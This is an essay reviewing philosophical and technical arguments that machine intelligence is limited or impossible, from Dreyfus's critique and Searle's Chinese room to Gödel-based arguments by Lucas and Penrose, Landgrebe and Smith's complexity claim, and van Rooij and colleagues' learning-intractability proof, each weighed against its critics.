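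Dreyfus developed the argument in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. He wrote that AI researchers assumed that people could state all knowledge as rules and that the world consists of separate facts. He put more weight on the human body and human needs, which make some things in a situation matter to us before we think about them.

If the first four steps are right, they give a positive reason for a limit on rule-based programs, even those nobody has written yet. But to extend that limit to all digital computers, Dreyfus needed the assumption in step 3 that a computer can use only what someone has made explicit. He defended this assumption largely by saying that no one could see an alternative. In a later paper, which Papert quotes, he wrote that it is "hard to imagine how a computer" could use a vague expectation of a whole to work out its parts. Papert, a mathematician at the Massachusetts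 Institute of Technology (MIT), called this the "unthinkable fallacy", meaning declaring a procedure impossible merely because one cannot think how to carry it out.

Papert had counterexamples. Take the equations

*x* + *y* = 101 and *x* − *y* = 99.

Adding the equations gives 2*x* = 200, so *x* is 100 and *y* is 1. Dreyfus's reasoning about words would imply that nobody could start solving them, because each unknown depends on the other. But a program can handle *x* as a definite symbol before its value is known. Papert also pointed out that human gamblers overlook allergies and quarrels. Since people sometimes miss relevant facts too, an occasional miss by a machine doesn't set it apart from them.

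These replies show that circular dependence need not stop a computer, and that Dreyfus sometimes compared machines with an impossibly perfect human. They don't solve the problem of relevance. Whoever writes Papert's equations has already decided which two quantities matter, while Dreyfus was asking how a program could decide that for itself. Papert wrote in anger and repeatedly called Dreyfus incompetent, but he acknowledged that ambiguity was a serious practical problem for programs that dealt with speech, images or text.

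Turing had already considered a similar but cruder argument, that people could not be machines because no set of rules could tell a person what to do in every situation. He agreed that no such set of rules was possible, but he distinguished rules of conduct, such as "stop at a red light", from the laws of nature that govern a body. A person without a complete set of rules might still obey those laws in every detail, and Turing knew of no circumstances in which we could say we had searched enough to conclude that no such laws existed. Dreyfus accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate any physical system that processes information, including the brain. He objected, much as Landgrebe and Smith later would, that nobody knew the brain's equations and that solving them would take far too long, but these are obstacles only to copying a brain.

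Dreyfus limited his claim to digital computers, though these are still a very large class. He did not claim that machine intelligence was impossible in principle. He wrote that the brain obviously produces intelligent behaviour and that a different kind of computer might do so too.

### Chess

Chess seemed to offer a clear test, because everyone agrees on who has won. A player typically has about 30 legal moves, so a program that looks six moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, must consider 30⁶, or 729 million, sequences. Programmers therefore made their programs ignore moves that looked unpromising, at the risk of missing a good one. Dreyfus argued that people first notice what matters in a position. He quoted a player who simply notices that a rook is undefended and only then works through the possible moves. Dreyfus called these two activities "zeroing in" and "counting out", and thought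 that programs could do only the second.

Dreyfus's claims about the future of chess programs are less clear than his critics or defenders suggest. He wrote that no chess program could then play even amateur chess, and reported that a ten-year-old beginner had beaten Newell and Simon's program in 1960. He described the limit in chess as only practical, since a computer could in principle calculate the whole game. But he also wrote that there would always be games that people could win and machines could not, because programs have to discard some moves. He put chess in a class of activities where significant progress would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort". He never said that computers could not play chess at all, although Papert used "Computers Can't Play Chess" as a heading in his reply.

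In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play chess against a program that Richard Greenblatt had written at MIT, and Dreyfus lost easily. The newsletter SIGART printed the game, with Dreyfus's sentence about amateur chess as the only comment. Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction. He was right about that sentence, but his report also made a prediction in its remark about a different sort of computer. Papert asked him whether Greenblatt's program counted as significant progress. If it did, the prediction had failed within two years. If it did not, the supposed boundary lay above ordinary human play, and researchers who hoped for ordinary human ability were not deluded.

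Dreyfus's explanation for the boundary was also faulty. He knew that Arthur Samuel's checkers program had beaten a former Connecticut champion, and he attributed its success to a program's ability to explore all the possibilities in checkers as many as twenty moves deep. Papert calculated that even with only five choices at each turn, there are 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, sequences, and that a computer examining a million sequences a second would need three years for one move. So Dreyfus's explanation of why Samuel's program played well could not be right, and the program's success was no evidence that chess was different in kind.

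In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a digital computer that examined about 200 million positions a second, beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Counting out had gone much further than Dreyfus expected. Simon had also been wrong, by thirty years. Dreyfus had put the board game go in the same class as chess, and his description of human play held up better there. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the leading player Lee Sedol in 2016, used neural networks to pick out promising moves and judge positions, and a search to work through the consequences. This is close to zeroing in followed by counting out. Dreyfus was right that strong go programs would need something besides counting out, but AlphaGo's developers achieved this on digital computers by training the networks.

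### Learning instead of rules

Dreyfus's criticism of rule-based AI has held up well outside games. Researchers spent decades trying to write down common sense. The best-known attempt, Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984, collected millions of hand-written statements and rules but did not give a computer anything like a person's everyday judgement. Translation programs became good enough for daily use only when developers trained them on large collections of translated text.

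People kept making a version of the argument after the era of rule-based AI. The New Atlantis' *Can Machines Have Common Sense?*, a 2021 review of a book by the computer scientist Erik Larson, uses the example of a coffee mug. The mug's owner knows countless facts about it, but when a draught blows through the window, the only one that matters is that the mug can hold down paper. The review reports Larson's view that this kind of thinking needs a major scientific breakthrough, because we do not know how to codify it in instructions or in a statistical model. This lack of an explanation became weaker evidence for his view once developers could train systems without codifying the ability first. Language models now answer many questions about mugs and draughts, although nobody has written them a rule for relevance.

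Hubert Dreyfus saw the importance of neural networks well before they worked at this scale. In a 1988 essay, he and his brother Stuart contrasted a school of AI based on logic and problem solving with one based on statistics and learning. They welcomed the second because a network can learn from examples without anyone stating the rules. But they doubted that networks would generalise as people do. Any set of examples fits many generalisations, and they argued that a network would need something like a human body, with human needs and feelings, to arrive at the ones people find natural.

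Their first point is sound, since examples alone never determine how to generalise to new cases. But it doesn't follow that only a body can supply the right preferences. A network's design and a very large amount of human writing might supply enough of them for many tasks, and the success of language models suggests that they do. How closely such models' generalisations match people's is still in dispute.

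A trained network on a digital computer follows exact rules for adding and multiplying numbers, but nobody has to write a separate rule for the fact that a mug can serve as a paperweight. The regress that Dreyfus described never starts, because no programmer is trying to state what is relevant. Turing allowed for this in 1950 when he distinguished rules of conduct from laws of behaviour, and when he described a learning machine whose teacher doesn't know what is going on inside it.

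Papert didn't foresee this route either. He distinguished absolute barriers, which no finite machine can cross, from gaps in theory and from shortages of money and talented people. He wrote that Dreyfus and his followers saw an absolute barrier to building even a mildly intelligent robot. Dreyfus had not shown that the problem of relevance was such a barrier. Papert thought the main obstacles were money and people. He expected intelligence to come from giving programs a great deal of knowledge and definite operations for using it, which would take a very large system. He classed people who expected it to emerge from randomly connected, self-organising machines as romantic extremists. Modern networks start with random connection strengths and adjust them in training, so they are closer to what the romantics had in mind than to what Papert expected.

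In *Has AI Succeeded?*, the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport (2026) argues that AI will permanently fall short only if some essential part of cognition cannot be produced by computation. He finds no generally accepted argument that any part is beyond computation, and concludes that there is no scientific reason to think AI cannot succeed. Dreyfus's argument about relevance does not show this either, since it depends on how a programmer gives a computer its knowledge. Rapaport also holds that AI, in the sense of reproducing cognition by computation, has not yet succeeded, and that language models' answers are not trustworthy. His conclusion removes a reason for saying AI will never succeed, but predicting success from it would also be an argument from ignorance.

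## The Chinese room and the luminous room

Dreyfus doubted that a rule-following program could cope with everyday situations. The philosopher John Searle imagined one that could, at least in conversation, and asked whether it would understand anything. Leibniz had raised a similar question in 1714 and concluded that no machine perceives. He wrote that if someone enlarged a thinking machine until we could walk around in it as in a mill, we would find parts pushing one another and nothing to explain a perception.

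### Searle's room

In the late 1970s, Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about simple stories. Given a story in which a man was served a burnt hamburger and stormed out without paying, such a program could answer that he had not eaten it, though this was not in the story. Some researchers thought that a program of this kind literally understood the story. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, called their view "strong AI", which holds that a computer with the right program has a mind, whatever the computer is made of.

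Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. The rules tell him which shapes to hand back for the shapes he is given. The people outside call what they hand in "questions" and what he hands back "answers", and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. By following the rules, he does everything a computer does when it runs a program, but he still understands no Chinese. So, he argued, running such a program cannot by itself give anything an understanding of Chinese.

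Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, set the argument out roughly like this:

1. Programs are formal. They handle symbols by their shapes (syntax).
2. Minds have contents. Thoughts are about something (semantics).
3. Syntax alone is not enough for semantics.
4. So running a program is not enough for having a mind.

The story of the room is there to support step 3.

The argument sets no limit on what machines can do, because Searle begins by assuming that the room performs as well as a native speaker. He wrote that a system could have human capacities in some area without any intentionality, by which he meant the way mental states are about things. His claim about understanding is also narrower than people often report. He denied only that running a program would be enough to make a machine think. He wrote that he had not tried to prove that a computer cannot think,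 and that people might one day make a thinking machine out of silicon chips. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* nevertheless says he intended to show that digital computers can never understand language or think.

The most popular objection is that the man is one part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rules and symbols and work outdoors, and that he would then contain the whole system but still not understand Chinese. This reply assumes that a man understands whatever any system inside him understands. Defenders of the objection suggested that he would contain two systems, one for English and one for Chinese, with little contact between them. Searle answered that the Chinese system would know only which squiggle follows which, but whether it knows more than that is the point in dispute.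 He also wrote that it was "not easy for me to imagine" how anyone outside the grip of an ideology could find the objection plausible. His difficulty imagining this is not evidence about whether the system understands Chinese.

### A magnet in a dark room

Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, thought that step 3 was nearly the same claim as the conclusion and that the room didn't establish it. Paul and Patricia Churchland, both philosophers, made their case by inventing an argument of the same form about light. In 1864 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell had suggested that light is an electromagnetic wave. The Churchlands imagined a critic who answers him:

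1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
2. The essential property of light is luminance.
3. Forces alone are not enough for luminance.
4. So electricity and magnetism are not enough for light.

To support step 3, the critic describes a man in a dark room who pumps a bar magnet up and down. According to Maxwell, this produces electromagnetic waves, so there should be light. But the room is pitch-black, and the critic finds it inconceivable that anyone could make light just by moving forces around.

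Maxwell was right, and it is easy to say now what the critic missed. The length of a wave is the speed of light divided by the frequency. A man who moves the magnet up and down once a second makes waves

300,000 km/s ÷ 1 per second = 300,000 km

long, which is more than three-quarters of the distance to the Moon. Waves of visible light are shorter than a thousandth of a millimetre. The man would have to move the magnet roughly 10¹⁵ times faster for anyone to see the result.

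In the 1860s Maxwell could not have won the argument this way. If he had said that the magnet was moving too slowly, the critic could have replied that, on Maxwell's own theory, the room already contained everything essential to light. The Churchlands thought he could only have insisted that step 3 begs the question, that the dark room shows nothing about the nature of light, and that physicists should find out whether electromagnetic waves behave as light does. Heinrich Hertz did this in the late 1880s. He made the waves with electric sparks and showed that they reflect and refract.

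The example is meant to expose an inference that also appears in Leibniz's mill. Someone looks at a system, finds no trace of a property, cannot conceive how the parts could produce it, and concludes that they cannot. The Churchlands also gave real precedents, such as the philosopher George Berkeley, who found it unintelligible that sound could be only waves in the air.

The Churchlands agreed with Searle that his room doesn't understand Chinese, and they expected little from programs of the kind he described. But they based their doubts on how such programs had performed, which was far slower than an animal's visual system at recognising objects. They hoped for more from networks modelled on the brain.

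### Do symbols have causal powers?

Searle replied that the analogy fails because electromagnetic radiation has physical effects that scientists could go on discovering, whereas symbols, considered as symbols, have no causal power except to bring about the program's next step. Further research therefore could not reveal hidden powers in 0s and 1s. A computer does have physical powers, such as giving off heat, but strong AI holds that the hardware is irrelevant. Searle concluded that defenders of strong AI cannot appeal to the hardware's powers without giving up their theory, and that the abstract program has no further powers to discover.

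This leaves out a third possibility, that understanding depends on how physical causes are arranged. A mousetrap can be made from wood or steel, but its parts have to push and release one another in the right order. A running program likewise arranges physical causes in a certain order, which is how it can land an aircraft, and many materials can share that arrangement. Defenders of strong AI can argue that the right causal arrangement produces understanding. They would have to show this, but Searle has not refuted it by pointing out that abstract symbols do nothing.

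Searle had a better point about simulation. A computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet, and he asked why a simulation of understanding should understand anything. The answer depends on what is simulated, because a computer that simulates someone adding two numbers does add them. Nobody has shown whether a computer that simulates understanding would also understand.

Searle also extended his argument to neural networks. He imagined a gymnasium full of people who speak only English, each doing the work of a part of the network, and observed that none of them understands Chinese. The Churchlands replied that no neuron in an English speaker's brain understands English. They also calculated how big the gym would have to be. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with about 10³ connections each, so with a person for every connection it would need

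10¹¹ × 10³ = 10¹⁴

people, the population of more than 10,000 Earths. Searle could fairly answer that size makes no difference to his logic. But the size does affect how far we should trust our sense that nothing in the gym understands, because nobody who pictures a gymnasium is picturing this.

The luminous room shows that Searle's Chinese room doesn't prove step 3. It doesn't show that step 3 is false, and the Churchlands admitted that it may be true. Searle's example still refutes anyone who treats good conversation as proof of understanding, because he describes a way of producing the answers that at least leaves open whether there is any understanding.

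### Failures of imagination

In his 1991 book *Consciousness Explained*, Daniel Dennett accused philosophers of mistaking a failure of imagination for an insight into necessity, which he called the Philosophers' Syndrome. He thought Searle's readers made this kind of mistake. They picture a man with a few slips of paper, but any program that could hold the conversation Searle describes would need enormous knowledge of the world and many layers of organisation.

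In his 1988 essay, Dennett had illustrated philosophers' "sense of silliness" about AI with a 1978 debate at Tufts University, in which the linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosopher Jerry Fodor attacked Schank's work. They first argued that it rested on a conceptual error. By the end, Chomsky conceded that the mind might turn out to be hundreds or thousands of makeshift devices working together, as Schank thought, but said this would be a shame because psychology would then not be "interesting". On Dennett's account, the objection had changed from a claim about what was possible to a matter of taste.

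Dennett accepted that there are sound proofs of impossibility, such as those that rule out squaring the circle with compass and straightedge, but he asked how anyone could tell them from failures of imagination. He wrote that philosophers answer with more analysis and AI researchers answer "Build it and see". A successful program shows that a capability is possible, though a failed one shows only that one design did not work. Building a program can't settle Searle's question, because he has already granted that the program converses perfectly.

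Patricia Churchland made a similar charge in her 1996 essay "The Hornswoggle Problem". The philosopher David Chalmers had argued that explaining everything the brain does would still leave a "hard problem", which is why experience accompanies any of it. Churchland replied that people who conclude from the mystery of consciousness that neuroscience cannot explain it are arguing from ignorance. A problem's mysteriousness, she wrote, is a fact about us and the present state of our science. Her reply works against anyone who says only "I can't see how neurons could do it". But Chalmers also argued that physical explanations describe only structure and function, and anyone who wants to refute him has to answer that argument too.

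### When failing to conceive something is evidence

Failing to conceive of something sometimes does show that it is impossible. For example, if there were a largest prime number, we could multiply together all the primes up to it and add 1. None of those primes would divide the result, so some larger prime would have to. The attempt to conceive of a largest prime fails because it leads to this contradiction, which anyone can check. Someone who tries and fails to picture how matter could think has not found a contradiction.

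Searle claimed that his was the first kind of failure. He called step 3 a logical truth and wrote that anyone who tries to imagine the opposite runs into inconsistencies. In his example, shuffling the symbols does produce Chinese thoughts, but the man in the room gets bored and starts treating the symbols as chess moves, while a woman at the window reads them as stock-market predictions. Searle asked whether the system was now giving off Chinese meanings, chess meanings or both.

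This is a good reason to think that the shapes of symbols alone do not determine their meaning, but it is not a contradiction. A defender of strong AI can say that meaning comes from how the whole system works and is connected to the world, regardless of what the man in the room decides to call the symbols. It would also be very hard to interpret hours of sensible Chinese answers as a legal game of chess, unless someone constructed the interpretation for that purpose. Searle had considered connecting the system to the world with cameras and motors, and replied that the man inside would only receive more symbols. That reply depends on the same intuition about the man, so it cannot independently support that intuition.

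People can also be wrong in thinking they have conceived something. Philosophers discuss "zombies", imaginary beings that behave exactly as conscious people do but experience nothing. In a reply to Owen Flanagan and Thomas Polger, Dennett pointed out that zombies must be just as likely as we are to develop words for mental states, because talking is behaviour. He thought that overlooking such points made zombies seem less preposterous than they are. Similarly, a reader who feels sure that nothing in the Chinese room understands Chinese may have imagined a much simpler room than Searle's argument requires.

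### From understanding back to performance

People have used Searle's argument to predict what machines will fail to do, although it sets no limit on how well they can perform. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It*, the computer scientist Bishop (2021) uses the Chinese room and two other arguments to support the claim that computation cannot produce understanding. Bishop then concludes that without understanding, machines will not transfer knowledge smoothly from one domain to another, that chatbots will always be prone to egregious behaviour, and that an "unbridgeable gap" separates machine problem solving from ours.

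These predictions depend on the premise that such performance requires understanding, which the Chinese room cannot establish. Bishop concedes that a device can often do a task without deep understanding, but holds that understanding matters in open-ended interactions. Yet in his retelling, the man in the room has effectively passed an unconstrained Turing test, which is an open-ended interaction. Bishop could consistently reply that the room is only hypothetical and that in practice no program without understanding would perform so well, but he would need separate evidence for that claim.

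Bishop does offer machines' mistakes as evidence. Microsoft's chatbot Tay began posting racist messages within a day of its release in 2016. Another Microsoft chatbot, XiaoIce, had for years averaged no more than 23 turns per conversation. Researchers altered a toy turtle so that an image-recognition network classified it as a rifle from every viewpoint they tested. Bishop says people still see a turtle because they understand what turtles are, and so can ignore incidental details.

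"Understanding" here means being able to pick out the features that matter. A machine without that ability will make mistakes, but the Chinese room gives no reason to think that programs can't have it. Elsewhere Bishop uses the word for something felt, as when he writes that Searle in the room might respond correctly to a joke in Chinese but would never find it funny. The Chinese room may show that programs lack this kind of understanding, but in that example the responses are correct without it. Bishop's predictions seem to follow from the Chinese room only if one overlooks this change of meaning.

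The mistakes are still evidence about the programs that made them, and perhaps about others built the same way. Bishop's prediction about egregious behaviour has held up so far. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler in public posts, which the company blamed on a faulty update. But people who understand who Hitler was have also praised him, so a lack of understanding is only one possible explanation.

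## Claimed proofs that machine intelligence is impossible

Searle's argument sets no limit on what machines can do, but other critics claim to have derived a limit that applies even to methods nobody has invented. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose based their arguments on a theorem of logic, Landgrebe and Smith based theirs on the complexity of the brain, and the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues based theirs on the time learning takes.

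### Gödel's theorem and the human mathematician

A formal system is a list of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them, exact enough for a computer program to check every step. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove some true statements about whole numbers.

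For any such system F, Gödel constructed a statement G about whole numbers that is true exactly when F does not prove it. If F did prove G, it could also prove that this proof exists, since that would be a fact of arithmetic. But this fact amounts to the denial of G, so F would be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is true.

In "Minds, Machines and Gödel" (1961), Lucas used this theorem to argue that no machine can equal a human mind. The task is to recognise every truth of arithmetic that a human mathematician can recognise, and the class of methods is every possible computer program. His argument runs roughly as follows:

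1. Suppose that some program matches a certain mathematician. Everything it would ever assert about arithmetic makes up the theorems of a formal system F.
2. The mathematician is consistent, so F is consistent.
3. By Gödel's theorem, F does not prove its own statement G, so the program never asserts G.
4. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
5. So the program does not match the mathematician after all.

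This argument has the right form for an impossibility proof, because nothing in it depends on how the program works. The problem is in step 4. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if F is consistent*, G is true, and the philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960 that F can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. But F contains everything the mathematician would ever assert about arithmetic, so the mathematician would have to know that his or her own reasoning will never lead to a contradiction.

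Very good logicians have been wrong about whether their own systems were consistent. Gottlob Frege spent years building a system from which he hoped to derive arithmetic. In June 1902, when the second volume of his work on it was about to appear, Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that the system contained a contradiction. Frege's axioms allowed a set of all the sets that are not members of themselves, and that set is a member of itself if and only if it isn't.

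Lucas knew that people contradict themselves, but he compared this to a machine's occasional malfunction. An inconsistent formal system of the usual kind proves everything, including that 2 + 2 = 5, whereas people who notice a contradiction withdraw one of their statements. A program can do the same. The statements that such a program makes over its lifetime need not be consistent, and if they are inconsistent, Gödel's theorem places no limit on them.

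Turing had raised the problem of fallibility before Lucas wrote. In a 1947 lecture he said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent", and that the theorems leave open how much intelligence a fallible machine might show. In his 1950 paper he answered what he called the mathematical objection by saying that its supporters had asserted without proof that no such limits apply to people. He also thought that we give wrong answers too often ourselves to be very pleased when a machine gives one. He added that a person can outdo one machine at a time in this way, but not all machines at once. Lucas could accept that last point, since he needed only to show that each machine differs from him in some respect, but this reply doesn't address fallibility.

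People also run into trouble if they claim to know that they are always right. One example uses the sentence "Lucas will never assert this sentence", a variant of one that the philosopher C. H. Whiteley used against Lucas in 1962. If Lucas asserts it, it is false. If he knows that he asserts only truths, he can work out that he will never assert it, which means that it is true. But if he states this conclusion, he has asserted the sentence. Other people can assert it without difficulty, but that hardly shows that they have better minds than Lucas. David Chalmers argued in 1995 that a similar assumption, that we know our own reasoning is sound, leads to a contradiction whether or not the mind is a program.

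Chalmers was replying to Penrose, who had revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and defended it at length in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Penrose concluded, more cautiously than Lucas, that mathematicians are "not using a knowably sound algorithm" to find out what is true. A sound algorithm produces only true statements. Mathematicians might still be using an algorithm that is sometimes wrong, or a sound one that nobody can know is sound. Gödel himself allowed that a machine matching human mathematical intuition might exist even if nobody could prove that it did match.

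Penrose thought that errors didn't matter much, because mathematicians agree about a mistake once someone points it out. He therefore considered the standards they are trying to meet rather than everything they say. But people's standards can also be faulty. Frege applied his axioms correctly, but one that had seemed to him to belong to logic led to a contradiction. Penrose also argued that if engineers trained robots to do mathematics, they would know the procedures that had produced the robots, so the algorithm would be knowable. This confuses knowing what a program is with knowing that it is sound. A language model's developers can read every number in it and still be unable to list the false statements it will make.

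Penrose suggested that the brain uses physics that no Turing machine can reproduce. Even if he was right, that would not show that thinking is beyond every physical device. The computer scientist Guerzhoy (2026) points out in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that, on this view, thinking may still be a computational process in some other sense. An engineer who understood that physics might be able to build a machine that used it.

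People still rely on the argument. *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025), an essay against AGI and the view that the mind is a computer, cites Lucas and Penrose for the claim that human mathematical insight goes beyond algorithms. But to apply Gödel's theorem to a particular AI system, one must first show that the system is consistent, which is impossible for systems that make frequent mistakes, as language models do.

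### Is the brain too complex to model?

Landgrebe and Smith's *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), which reached a second edition in 2025, starts from the brain instead of from logic. William Rapaport reviewed the first edition. According to Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, the core of their argument is this:

1. The only way to engineer intelligence comparable to a person's is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
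2. To do that, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour.
3. The human brain is a complex system.
4. Nobody can model complex systems mathematically in a way that predicts their behaviour.
5. So AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith's argument applies to every program that runs on a computer, because they define a computer as a machine that uses a mathematical model to turn numerical inputs into numerical outputs. The standard they set is a machine that could replace people in complex tasks in natural environments, and they hold that "inexact predictions are insufficient" for this.

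Step 4 depends on what they mean by a complex system. They say that such systems are non-ergodic, which means that one loses information by averaging over space and time. For example, suppose that many people each start with £100 and toss a coin 100 times. Heads multiplies a player's money by 1.5 and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The expected amount grows by 5% a round (½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05), so the expected amount at the end is

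£100 × 1.05¹⁰⁰ ≈ £13,150.

But a typical player gets 50 heads and 50 tails, and ends with

£100 × 1.5⁵⁰ × 0.6⁵⁰ ≈ £0.52.

The high average comes from a few very lucky players, so it is a terrible guide to what will happen to any one person.

Landgrebe and Smith also say that complex systems are non-Markovian, which means that their next step depends on more than the last one or two steps. In chess, for example, a player cannot castle if the king has moved, even if it has since returned to its square, so someone who sees only the current board cannot tell whether castling is legal.

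Neither property puts a system beyond mathematics. The coin game is non-ergodic, but a schoolchild can write down its rules and calculate the odds of every outcome. A chess program handles castling by recording whether the king and rooks have moved. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that a brain is enormously more complicated than either game and that its rules keep changing, but then they would need an argument that goes beyond these two properties. They also come close to making step 4 true by definition, because they describe complex systems as ones that cannot be modelled well enough to give reliable predictions. They cite a book by Stefan Thurner and his co-authors for this description, but Rapaport notes that Thurner and his co-authors also wrote there that "complex systems are algorithmic" and that it is wrong to call them incomprehensible.

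Rapaport's main objection is that Landgrebe and Smith have shown at most a limit of current techniques. They write that complex systems do not meet the conditions for "any known type of mathematical model". Their conclusion that AGI is impossible also requires that there be no other types, which they do not prove. Rapaport gives a small example of how easily one can overlook possibilities. The book lists three types of logic that Turing machines can compute, and he names three more. Researchers at the university where he and Smith both worked had been using one of these, relevance logic, in AI for some 40 years.

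Because the book's title contains the word "never", its claim covers all future mathematics and needs more support than the absence of a good candidate today. A defender might answer that nobody should count on mathematics that does not exist. This is reasonable advice to someone who predicts AGI by a certain date, but it does not show that such mathematics will never be found.

Rapaport also doubts that AGI needs a perfect model. People drive without predicting traffic exactly, and they hold conversations without being able to predict what the other person will say. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have the sort of reliability that a mathematical proof provides, but Rapaport thinks a sensible standard is whether they cause fewer serious accidents than people do. Similarly, engineers send probes to other planets even though there is no usable general formula for the paths of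 three bodies that attract one another. They calculate an approximate path, observe where the probe goes, and correct its course.

He also doubts step 1. He distinguishes emulating a system (reproducing in detail what happens inside it) from simulating it (producing the same outputs by any method), and he thinks many AI researchers, perhaps most, want only to simulate. People also vary greatly in intelligence, and a machine would only have to fall somewhere within the human range.

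Landgrebe and Smith also reject the alternative of training a system on examples instead of modelling the brain. They argue that training works only if the examples represent the situations the system will meet later. Because language and social life keep changing, "there is no distribution from which one could sample adequate training material". They still defended an argument of this kind in 2026. Such an argument is stronger than the claim about known mathematics because it would apply to every method of learning from samples, including methods nobody has invented.

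But people also learn from the past in a changing world. Suppose a friend explains a card game she invented this morning. Nobody has played it yet, but you can, because you learned long ago how to follow explanations. A program that had learned this more general skill could do the same, with the rules of the new game as part of its input. Landgrebe and Smith credit people with further resources, such as shared background knowledge and the speaker's intentions. They may be right that these help, but they would have to show that no program could have anything that serves the same purpose. The fact that the world changes doesn't settle in advance how well a trained system will cope with new situations, but researchers can measure it.

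### Learning human behaviour from examples

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to have proved that nobody can create machine intelligence in practice through learning from data. They do not claim that it is impossible in principle, because they accept that thinking may be a form of computation. They write that any AI system made in the next few decades or so is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind.

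They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a source *D*. Each example pairs a situation *s* with something that a person might do in it, and none of them contains errors. She may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The problem they call AI-by-Learning is to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, such that

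Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + *ε*(*n*).

Here *B* is the set of possible behaviours, *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours that would be human-like in situation *s*, and *n* is the number of binary digits needed to describe a situation. The fraction |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| is the success rate of choosing a behaviour at random. The program has to beat this rate by a margin *ε*(*n*), which may shrink as situations get more complicated, but no faster than 1/*nᵈ* for some fixed *d*. For example, if there are two possible behaviours and only one is human-like, random choice succeeds half the time. With *n* = 100 and a margin of 1/*n*, a program that succeeds 51% of the time is good enough. Dr. Ingenia does not have to find such a program every time, as long as her chance of finding one is not negligible.

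This looks like a very low bar, but van Rooij and colleagues argue that the problem is intractable. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*². If the time grows like 2ⁿ instead, it soon becomes hopeless. For *n* = 100, a computer that performs a billion steps a second needs a hundred-thousandth of a second for *n*² steps and about 40 trillion years for 2ⁿ steps. Their result doesn't show that learning takes exactly 2ⁿ steps. It implies that no method always succeeds within a fixed power of *n*, provided that a standard assumption of computer science is true. (The assumption is roughly that there are problems whose solutions are easy to check but hard to find. Most computer scientists believe it, but nobody has proved it.)

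The proof is a reduction, which means that it shows how a fast solution to one problem would give a fast solution to another that is already known to be hard. The hard problem is called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone gets a supply of examples, each a string *x* of *n* digits with a single digit *y* as its label, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some fast program of at most a given length predicts every label correctly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The problem is to say which. One might expect it to be easy to tell perfection from chance, but Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is intractable. The reduction then goes like this:

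1. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a fast method M that solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance problem and give its examples to M, treating each *x* as a situation and each *y* as a behaviour.
3. Test the program that M produces on new examples. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".
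5. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly and with a high probability of being right, which contradicts Hirahara's result. So M does not exist.

Each step is valid if M works on whatever examples it receives. But Dr. Ingenia wanted a method that works on human behaviour, and the examples in step 2 can come from almost anywhere. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, identified this as the central flaw. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem, *D* stands for human behaviour, but in their proof it stands for any source of examples that a fast program could generate. They have shown that no method can learn from every such source, and computer scientists had known something close to that since the 1980s. A method may still be able to learn from human behaviour in particular.

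Guerzhoy shows the error in the proof by applying it to a different subject. The proof uses no facts about people, so one can replace human behaviour with photographs and their labels. It would then show that no program can learn to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, although researchers trained a neural network to do this in 2012. It would also show that no program can learn to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale, which is a trivial task. A class of problems can be hard as a whole even though many of its members are easy. For example, no known method quickly solves every puzzle that asks whether some assignment of "true" and "false" makes a logical formula true, but there is a fast method for formulas that are lists of conditions involving only two variables each.

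Van Rooij and colleagues argue that the real task is at least as hard as Dr. Ingenia's, because she has perfect data and real engineers do not. But the proof also requires her method to handle sources that real engineers will never meet, such as one that labels each string by running it through a cipher with a secret key. Her task is therefore easier than the real one in some ways and harder in another, so its difficulty is not a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task.

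One reply is that the proof does restrict *D*, since a fast program has to be able to generate the examples. Guerzhoy answers that this restriction is far too weak, because it allows sources full of strings that no human would ever produce. People's chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess, and a learner can exploit such regularities.

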